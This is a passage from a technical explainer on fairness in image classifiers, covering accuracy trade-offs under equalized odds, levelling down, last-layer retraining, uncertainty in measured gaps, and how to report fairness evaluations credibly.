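| Blond women | 0.848 | 0.794 | 0.923 |
| Blond men | 0.529 | 0.794 | 0.923 |
| Non-blond women | 0.966 | 0.979 | 0.923 |
| Non-blond men | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.923 |
| Average over the training set | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |

Equalizing error rates lowers accuracy by 0.7 points here, and balancing the classes lowers it by another 2.8. An engineer who wants only equalized odds can fit a head on balanced data, then adjust its constant to recover some accuracy. In a real network, the features may be less informative for one sex, so this adjustment could reopen the gap in error rates, and the engineer should measure it again. An engineer who wants high worst-group accuracy has a reason to accept the full 3.5-point loss, because the single threshold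 still mislabels a fifth of blond people.

Better features reduce both losses in accuracy. If the noise in the hair feature had a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.7, the balanced head would classify 99.8% of every group correctly. Its average accuracy would then be less than 0.1 percentage points below that of the head from standard training.

The single threshold also makes the blond label much less reliable for men, which overall accuracy does not show. Of the people it labels blond, 92% of the women but only 44% of the men are blond, compared with 89% and 80% under standard training. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova (2017) showing that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels across demographic groups.

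### Three ways to equalise error rates

In a second invented example, unlike the first, both groups have the same base rate. A network screens photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men for skin cancer, and 200 people of each sex have it. The network detects 90% of the cancers in women and 70% of those in men, and it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people of each sex. The next table shows three ways to close the gap in detection rates without changing the false positive rate.

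| Change | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Cancers missed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Raise the men's rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Lower the women's rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.86 |
| Move both rates | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.88 |

The equalized-odds gap is zero after each change, but the network misses three times as many cancers after one change as after another. If the miss rates for women and men both move, accuracy stays the same, because the network misses 20 more cancers in women and 20 fewer in men.

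An engineer could easily lower the women's rate by making random decisions for some women, here a quarter of them, as in the earlier hair example. Raising the men's rate without more false alarms requires better evidence about men, which could come from the existing features, retrained earlier layers or new data.

Without better evidence, the engineer can still lower the men's threshold. Suppose the scores of healthy men and men with cancer follow normal distributions with the same spread. Detecting 90% of the cancers in men then raises their false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.30. This satisfies equal opportunity with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.86 from making the network worse for women. But it misses 40 cancers instead of 120 and raises 160 more false alarms, so it is the better option if missing one cancer is worse than two false alarms.

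Full equalized odds would also require raising the women's false positive rate to 0.30. That would lower accuracy to 0.74 and help no one, since it would only add false alarms among healthy women.

The difficulty in this example is that the photographs distinguish healthy people from people with cancer less well among men. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) measures this separability by a quantity called Chernoff information:

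C(P_0, P_1) = −min over λ from 0 to 1 of log Σ_x P_0(x)^λ P_1(x)^(1−λ).

P_0 and P_1 are the distributions of the inputs for the two labels, and higher separability allows a lower error rate. With normally distributed scores, separability is 0.82 for the women in the example and 0.41 for the men. In the paper's analysis, accuracy and equal opportunity do not conflict when separability is the same in both demographic groups. When it differs, equal opportunity requires at least one group's classifier to be worse than the best available for that group. Better measurements of the less separable group, such as sharper photographs of men's skin, can remove this conflict.

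Equalizing error rates can lower accuracy even when the labels are equally separable in both groups. Chernoff information, which measures separability, does not depend on how common each label is. In the hair example, the feature is equally informative for both sexes, but equalizing error rates still lowers accuracy by 0.7 points because the base rates differ.

### One repair with opposite effects on accuracy

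When Le and colleagues applied deep feature reweighting, average accuracy rose on the Waterbirds dataset but fell on a dataset of skin lesion photographs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and group | Original head | New head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Waterbirds, landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
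| Waterbirds, waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Waterbirds, average | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Skin, benign without patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Skin, benign with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Skin, malignant without patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Skin, malignant with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Skin, average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under the original head. That group's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 85.8% on skin lesions. But after retraining, a different group had the lowest accuracy on each dataset. The lowest accuracy of any group rose from 72.9% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 77.7% on skin lesions, so the improvement on skin lesions was about 13 points by this measure instead of 21.

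On Waterbirds, accuracy rose for both groups on unusual backgrounds and fell slightly for both groups on usual ones, as expected if the new head relied less on the background. On skin lesions, accuracy rose for both malignant groups and fell for both benign ones, which suggests a general shift towards predicting "malignant". Some shift of this kind was likely even if patches played no part, because the training set had 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining data had equal numbers of each.

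The accuracy on malignant images supports this explanation. A network that relied on patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do worse on malignant lesions with a patch, but the original network correctly classified 65.0% of those and 64.4% of the malignant lesions without one. The pasted patches may have looked too different from those in the training images to affect its predictions. Either way, patches do not explain why it missed more than a third of the cancers in the images without them.

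Whether the repair was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the test images without a patch (479 malignant and 1,658 benign, half of each class), the new head detected about 103 more cancers and wrongly flagged about 275 more benign lesions, or 2.7 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found. An engineer could change this balance by adjusting the head's constant.

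The effect on average accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the test data. Half of the Waterbirds test images of each class show an unusual background, compared with 5% of the training images. If s_g is the share of group g in a population and d_g is its change in accuracy, average accuracy changes by

Σ_g s_g d_g.

When the groups are weighted by their shares of the test set, the new head raises average accuracy by 2.4 points. When they are weighted by their shares of the training set, it lowers average accuracy by 2.8 points, from 98.1% to 95.3%. Both calculations use the same heads and the same accuracy within each group. If landbirds and waterbirds appear in the training proportions, the new head is more accurate on average when more than about 29% of the birds are on unusual backgrounds.

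The same adjustment makes the drop in accuracy on skin lesions larger. With groups weighted by their shares in the training set, which has no malignant images with patches, average accuracy would fall from 93.1% to 86.0% instead of from 90.1% to 87.4%. An engineer should therefore calculate the drop using the group shares expected where the model will be used, which may differ from those in both the training and test sets.

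### When fairness constraints raise accuracy

A fairness constraint can also improve accuracy if the training data misrepresent one demographic group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse cases where positive examples from a disadvantaged group are missing from the data, and cases where people have wrongly labelled some of the group's positive examples as negative.

Suppose an employer uses a test to predict which applicants are suitable. In both demographic groups, two-thirds of the applicants who score in the upper half are suitable, as are one-third of those in the lower half. The most accurate rule accepts the upper half and is right about two-thirds of the applicants. Now suppose two-thirds of the suitable applicants from group B are missing from the records.

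| Applicants from B | Suitable, full population | Unsuitable, full population | Suitable, in the records | Unsuitable, in the records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper half of scores | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Lower half of scores | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

In the records, most applicants from B are unsuitable, even in the upper half. A classifier trained only for accuracy will reject every applicant from B if it can use a separate rule for that group. It will be correct for 75% of the recorded applicants but only 50% of the full population.

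Equal opportunity can prevent this. Accepting the upper half gives a true positive rate of 200/300 in the records for B, the same as the 600/900 in the full population. The missing applicants do not change this rate because they are a random sample of the suitable ones, so the best rule still satisfies the constraint. Rejecting everyone from B would satisfy it only if the classifier also rejected every suitable applicant from group A, whose records are accurate. In this example, rejecting all of these applicants would reduce the measured error only if B made up more than three-quarters of all applicants.

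Testing on the same records would hide the benefit. The constrained rule correctly classifies 66.7% of the recorded applicants from B, compared with 75% for the rule that rejects them all, so the constraint appears to lower accuracy by 8.3 points. In the full population, it raises accuracy for B by 16.7 points.

Unlike equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity each work under only one of the two kinds of bias. Suppose no applicants are missing, but the employer has recorded a third of the suitable applicants from B as unsuitable. The best rule still has a true positive rate of two-thirds in the records, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its measured false positive rate is 500/1,200, or 0.417, for B and 0.333 for A, so it violates equalized odds. The best rule satisfies demographic parity when labels are wrong, but not when applicants are missing, because only 500 of the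 1,200 recorded applicants from B are then in the upper half.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting the data. Training on group-balanced data would restore the best rule in both versions of this example, because suitable applicants would again outnumber unsuitable ones in the upper half. Last-layer retraining on balanced data could therefore raise true accuracy for the same reason as an equal-opportunity constraint.

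The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the two demographic groups have the same base rate, that the best classifiers have the same error rate in both, and that their errors are spread evenly. It also assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can use or infer group membership. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of classifiers, which would include linear heads. Its theorem still requires the most accurate classifier in the class to be already fair on the true data, and robust in a sense the paper defines. In the invented hair example, the most accurate head has an equalized-odds gap of 0.320, so neither theorem applies.

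The training data alone cannot show whether a difference in base rates is real. In the records with missing applicants, 25% of B and 50% of A are suitable, although the true figure is 50% for both. An engineer needs outside evidence, such as a new sample with carefully checked labels. Blum and Stangl cite research on some alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across demographic groups but lead to very different arrest rates. Ekanayake and colleagues chose demographic parity partly because labels may contain historical bias. When labels are biased, measuring accuracy against them gives a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity.

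### Levelling down

When a fairness method narrows the gap between demographic groups but lowers average accuracy, both groups may be worse off, although many researchers assume that the worse-served group has gained. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing methods that train whole networks, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, and found that the worse-served group usually did not gain on CelebA. Averaged over 13 attributes, every method lowered accuracy for both women and men. The gaps narrowed because accuracy fell more for the better-served sex.

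To explain this, Zietlow and colleagues divide each demographic group's error into three parts. N is noise in the labels, B is systematic error that remains however the training sample varies, and V is error that depends on the particular sample. For demographic groups 0 and 1, the expected gap in error is

|(N_0 + B_0 + V_0) − (N_1 + B_1 + V_1)|.

For a large image network, the noise N and the bias B are close to zero, because each photograph has a single recorded label and the network can fit nearly all of them. The remaining gap between the groups is the difference in variance, |V_0 − V_1|, which a penalty on training photographs cannot measure. The penalty can still narrow the gap by disturbing training enough to make the network worse for everyone.

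In smaller models, N and B dominate, and training data can reveal them. A linear head on frozen features is closer to this case. Mao and colleagues' balanced head still made errors on its training photographs, and their max-min objective raised worst-group accuracy on new photographs. The results for whole networks therefore do not show that a penalty on the last layer will level down.

Zietlow and colleagues also tried to help the worst-served group directly by creating more training images for it. To choose the group, they repeatedly checked during training which one had the lowest accuracy on held-out data. They made each new image by using an image generator to blend a photograph with similar ones that had the same label. The table shows averages over 32 CelebA attributes, in per cent or percentage points.

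| Experiment | Method | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women and men, 10,000 images | Standard | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| Women and men, 10,000 images | Generated images | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Standard | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Generated images | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worse-served sex, but the gap between the sexes widened. A researcher who looked only at the gap would have preferred the less accurate network. In the second experiment, the method targeted all four combinations of sex and label. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error in the worst group and collecting more data for that group.

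Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, also object to levelling down on moral grounds. They propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum for a chosen rate instead of requiring equality. In the screening example, a clinic could require the network to detect at least 85% of the cancers in each demographic group, and the women's rate could stay at 90%. With the existing evidence, reaching 85% for men would raise their false positive rate to about 0.22, but no cancers would be missed just to make the groups' rates equal.

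A minimum rate can also allow a lasting difference. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that no real system distributes benefits and harms ideally, so it matters who bears the deviations. Errors that fall mostly on one demographic group may be a sign of structural injustice, even if every group is above the minimum. In their example, a teacher gives a C to every student from a small group who deserves a B. The grading looks fair across the whole class, and only a comparison between the groups reveals the bias.

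This is a good argument for measuring the gap, but a weaker one for closing it by any means. Giving the other students a C would equalize the averages without correcting how the teacher treats anyone. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that requiring equality risks levelling down, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether to require equality or a minimum.

How much a difference in error rates matters depends on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Such errors seem unfair to Black defendants if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. If it can lead to prison, a court might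 accept lower overall accuracy so that wrongful detention does not fall mainly on one group, or it could decline to use the tool.

Lazar and Stone, also covered in the encyclopedia entry, propose a more limited requirement. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. This can justify some loss for the better-served group, but only if predictions for the worse-served group improve. In the screening example, it would support more research on men's photographs and perhaps a lower threshold for men, but not ignoring a quarter of the women's photographs.

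If a clinic can offer only 100 follow-up appointments, flagging fewer women may free appointments for men with cancer. Lowering the women's detection rate is then not levelling down, because some men benefit. Whether the trade-off is fair depends on how many cancers the clinic would find under each rule. Neither the gap nor the overall accuracy shows that number.

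## Judging whether the repaired model is fairer

A sound test uses photographs held out from the repair. It measures the rates in every group, the uncertainty in those rates and the trade-off with accuracy. It then checks the model for a second sensitive attribute and on a changed population.

### Untouched data and separate rates

Test data are untouched only if nobody has used them to choose the penalty weight, the number of training steps, the threshold or the method. The first results to report are each demographic group's true and false positive rates before and after the repair, because the gap between groups alone can mislead. It can shrink because the model got worse for the better-served group (levelling down), even while errors increase for the worse-served group.

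In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used US census records to compare regularly updated employment classifiers with the original, unchanged ones. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rate between White and Black people by 0.69 percentage points, but it raised the rate for Black people by 0.56 points. When each record was weighted by the number of people it represents, the same predictions showed that updating had widened the gap by 0.53 points. An engineer should therefore decide which population the test represents before measuring fairness.

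### The error from 180 photographs

If a model is right about a share p of a group, and the test set contains n people from that group, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, at an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 180) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 6 points, either way. The 2,480 blond women add almost nothing to the error, so the gap in true positive rate between men and women is also uncertain by about 6 points. If FDR's gap of 0.107 is a gap in true positive rate, the true gap could be from about 0.05 to 0.17.

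Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 1,600 photographs of blond men. All of CelebA has only 1,749, and a random sample with the test set's proportions would need about 177,000 photographs to include 1,600 of them. Searching for photographs of blond men and testing on them separately is much easier.

The calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent, but CelebA has many pictures of the same people. Cherepanova and colleagues used a face-recognition test set with about nine pictures per person. If each blond man appeared three times and the correlation between errors on his photographs were 0.5, the variance would double and the standard error would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 points.

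The simple formula fails for very small groups. If a model is right about all 20 members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test sample many times, also gives zero, because the model is right about everyone in each redrawn sample. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For this group of 20, the Wilson interval, which the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for rates such as accuracy, runs from 84% to 100%.

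### Why more seeds do not help enough

Mao and colleagues average their results over twenty random seeds and report no error bars. Averaging reduces the variation that comes from training, but every seed faces the same 180 blond men. If that sample happens to contain unusually difficult photographs, all twenty results will be too low. The variance of the average over K seeds is approximately

σ²_test + σ²_seed / K.

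Suppose the test sample contributes an error of 0.030 and single runs vary by 0.026. Averaging over twenty seeds shrinks the error from run-to-run variation to 0.006, but the total error is still 0.031, and a thousand seeds would only reduce it to 0.030.

A bootstrap of the test set does not measure variation in training. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, for example, holds each method's learned parameters fixed while resampling the evaluation data. An engineer who wants to compare training methods, and not just two finished models, needs to estimate both the error from sampling the test set and the variation in training.

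### Comparing two models on the same people

Two models tested on the same photographs tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired bootstrap takes this into account.

1. Record both models' predictions for every test photograph.
2. Within each of the four groups, draw as many photographs as the group contains, with replacement. Keep both predictions for each photograph drawn.
3. Compute both models' rates and the differences between the models.
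4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

If the test set shows the same person several times, step 2 should draw people instead of photographs.

When two models are compared on a group, only the photographs they disagree on affect the difference in accuracy. Sulaiman and Roy report an advantage for the Fairness Stitch over FDR on CelebA. If that advantage lies in true positive rates, it amounts to about five photographs of blond men.

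The reported results do not show which men the two models labelled differently, but two hypothetical cases show the range of possibilities. If the Fairness Stitch corrected five of the other model's errors and made no new ones, two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16. If it corrected 20 errors and made 15 new ones, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points, which is larger than the difference. Neither case meets the usual 5% standard of significance.

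### Measured gaps are too large on average

A gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. For a classifier with no true equalized-odds gap, the average measured gap is approximately

√(2/π) × √(σ²_TPR + σ²_FPR),

where σ_TPR and σ_FPR are the standard errors of the differences in true and false positive rate. On UTKFace's test set, a classifier with 78% accuracy in every group would have an average measured gap of about 0.02. FDR's reported gap there is 0.026, so it may have almost no true gap, and the test set could hardly distinguish it from a method with an even smaller one.

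Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that many common measures of group differences are biased upward. In one real dataset, the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for this bias.

The bias also affects comparisons between models. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, an old model has no true gap and an updated one has a true gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant people in one demographic group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's measured gap averages 2 points, so the measured increase averages 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten test periods cuts the random variation by two-thirds but leaves this error unchanged. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true increase in 12% of 2,000 simulated tests.

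The simplest precaution is to compare the models separately on each group's rates, which do not have this bias because they involve no absolute value. The engineer should also set a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, below which a change is too small to matter. If the interval includes changes on both sides of the margin, the result is inconclusive.

A procedure that gives more definite answers is not necessarily better. In one set of 2,000 simulated tests, Ceross and Zhu changed only how they placed the bootstrap interval. Correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, including 13 false claims that the gap had narrowed.

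### Single combined scores

For equalized odds, Mao and colleagues tuned their methods by accuracy minus the gap, a score they call AF. On CelebA, FDR scores 0.892 − 0.107 = 0.785 and plain balancing scores 0.908 − 0.207 = 0.701.

If a point of gap is worth w points of accuracy instead of one, FDR beats balancing only when

w × (0.207 − 0.107) > 0.908 − 0.892,

which means w must exceed 0.16. The same calculation for all five of Mao and colleagues' methods gives the following ranges.

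| Value of a point of gap, in points of accuracy | Best method on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Below 0.006 | Whole network, with penalty |
| 0.006 to 0.04 | New head, validation set |
| 0.04 to 0.13 | New head, balanced sample |
| 0.13 to 0.20 | New head, validation set, with penalty |
| Above 0.20 | FDR |

FDR is therefore the better choice for anyone who weights the gap at least a fifth as much as accuracy. These boundaries are approximate because they depend on small differences and on settings that Mao and colleagues chose for w = 1. If FDR truly narrowed the gap by only 5 points more than balancing, instead of 10, the break-even value would double to 0.32.

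Giving equal weight to accuracy and the gap in true positive rate is not neutral, because a percentage point of accuracy represents roughly 200 test photographs, while a percentage point of the gap represents only about two photographs of blond men.

AF can also give a useless classifier a high score. With plain accuracy in the formula, a network that labelled nobody blond would score 0.867, higher than FDR. Sulaiman and Roy use balanced accuracy instead, which lowers that network's score to 0.5. Some results are still close under their version. On UTKFace, the Fairness Stitch scores 0.735 and FDR 0.734.

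### Comparing whole trade-off curves

The result of comparing two tuned models depends partly on how their developers tuned them. On CelebA, Sulaiman and Roy gave FDR a penalty weight ten times the one Mao and colleagues had selected. A different weight might have moved FDR to the same point as the Fairness Stitch, or past it.

A trade-off curve avoids the need to choose one weight. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as the smallest gap that a class of models can reach at each level of accuracy:

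τ(ψ) = min over models h of gap(h), subject to accuracy(h) ≥ ψ.

A single network that takes the penalty weight as an extra input can trace the trade-off curve between fairness and accuracy, which cuts computation at least tenfold compared with training a model for every weight. This saving matters less for last-layer methods, since an engineer can quickly fit dozens of heads on stored features.

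To compare methods fairly, the engineer should give each the same number of attempts. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of every method with randomly chosen settings. The engineer should then use validation data to pick the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and measure those on the test set. Picking them on the test set would favour models that scored well by chance. If five equally good heads had independent errors of 3 points, the one with the best score would, on average, look 3.5 points better than it was. The effect would be smaller for heads tested on the same photographs, because they share much of their error.

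Choosing between two heads at random for each photograph gives an accuracy between theirs and a gap no larger than the weighted average of their gaps, so two points are enough for a rough curve. Mixing Mao and colleagues' balanced head with FDR in this way can give an accuracy of 0.901 with a gap of about 0.163. Adding the penalty on the unbalanced validation set gave the same accuracy with a gap of 0.153, which is smaller by only one percentage point, or about two blond men.

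Curves need intervals as well. Taufiq and colleagues tested a single model on two samples from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, and got two different curves. One looked clearly worse at accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, purely by chance. One of their tools for building intervals is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and gives a margin of

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

at 95% confidence. For 180 blond men, this is 10 points either way, compared with 6 from the normal approximation.

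### Checking a second attribute

A repair can narrow the gap between women and men but create one between young and old people, which Cherepanova and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. The true positive rates below are invented, and each row represents the same number of blond people.

| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Young women | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Older women | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
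| Young men | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Older men | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gap between sexes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between ages | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both repairs close the gap between the sexes, but Repair A creates one between age groups. Repair B leaves a gap that appears only when groups are defined by sex and age together.

Cherepanova and colleagues found the first pattern on chest X-rays. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, an equal-loss penalty cut the difference in AUC between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups widened. Most of the narrowing between the sexes also came from levelling down, since AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.835 for men and rose only from 0.808 to 0.819 for women. The test set was too small to give a reliable estimate of the age effect, so that result is only a warning.

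Cherepanova and colleagues' face-recognition results are based on more data. A network trained to separate women's faces more strongly lost accuracy on all four racial groups in another dataset, but it lost 4.6 points for Asian people compared with 2.6 for Indian people. The researchers suggest that large networks are prone to this because they can easily move their decision boundaries around clusters of similar images.

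Neither Mao and colleagues nor Sulaiman and Roy tested their last-layer methods for gerrymandering. Sex is the only sensitive attribute in both studies. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on artificial images by Ghaznavi and colleagues, where DFR did worse when they balanced the data by only one of two misleading attributes. The problem may be smaller for a linear head because it has less freedom than a whole network, but it can still shift errors from one sex to one age group if the features encode age. UTKFace also has race labels, so a first test would need no new annotation.

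Combining attributes soon produces very small groups. If half of CelebA's 180 blond test men were young, the standard error for each half would be 4.2 points at 80% accuracy. *meval* lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are combined. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of fake talking-head videos on eight combinations of gender and race. One detector's false-positive disparity score was 41, with a 95% interval from 25 to 69. Testing many groups also makes chance findings more likely. With eight independent 95% intervals, the probability that at least one misses the true value is about a third.

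### A changed population

Even an accurate test describes only the population it sampled. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses one common change, in which a label becomes more or less common within a demographic group but the features of people with that label are distributed as before. Equalized odds then carries over exactly to the new population because it compares only people with the same label, whereas demographic parity does not carry over.

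Suppose a medical classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both sexes, and 20% of each sex has the disease. It flags 20% of women and the same share of men. If the disease rate among women rises to 30%, it will flag 27.5% of them, although neither the classifier nor its error rates have changed. New cameras, clinics or symptoms can change how people with the same label appear in the data, and then equalized odds may fail too. The engineer should therefore repeat the test on data from the place where the model will run.

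Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed such changes across 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals over 11 years. They trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes.

Updating the models did not reliably stop the accuracy gap between the sexes from growing. Davis and colleagues recalibrated a model whenever its predicted risks became less reliable for the population as a whole. This brought the gap back to near its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and had no effect for pneumonia. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so a model could look sound overall while it became worse for women.

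Whether the gap between the sexes grew or shrank also depended on the measure. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap widened, while the calibration gap narrowed because the predicted risks became less reliable for men. The models used hospital records, not images, but the population can also change after an image classifier is repaired.

*Fairness Drift* (2026) studies a model whose assigned values stay fixed until the next update, while the market moves faster in some segments than in others. Market movements between updates therefore determine which people the model overvalues or undervalues.

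### How later training can undo a repair

In *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained a small network on 60% of the Adult income data with an equalized-odds penalty. Its gaps between groups in true and false positive rates summed to 0.008. After they fine-tuned only the final layer on new data from the same dataset, the sum averaged 0.186 over ten runs. A comparable network trained without the penalty had a sum of 0.223, so most of the bias had returned.

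FDR is especially vulnerable to this because its repair consists entirely of a new head, and the repair is lost if another engineer later replaces that head with one fitted to unbalanced data. Every later update must therefore include the balanced sample and the penalty. Even a penalty may remove only some of the bias. When Zhang and Zhou fine-tuned the unfair network with an equalized-odds penalty, the strongest setting lowered the sum from 0.223 to 0.147 and raised the prediction error from 16.2% to 18.8%.

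According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), developers typically audit such systems at launch and rarely monitor them afterwards. In the paper's example, a credit model's overall accuracy holds steady after retraining while its demographic-parity gap widens. An engineer can catch this by keeping the old model and running both versions on the same newly labelled people after every update.

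### What a credible report must contain

- The source of the test data, the number of people and photographs in each group, and confirmation that nobody used them to make choices.
- Every group's true and false positive rates before and after the repair, with intervals.
- A paired comparison with a plain balanced head, with test-sample error and variation between seeds shown separately.
- The smallest change that matters, fixed in advance, and a plain statement if the result is inconclusive.
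- Trade-off curves from equally thorough tuning of each method.
- Results for a second sensitive attribute and for combinations with enough people.
- Results for the population in which the model will run, and the events that will trigger a new test.
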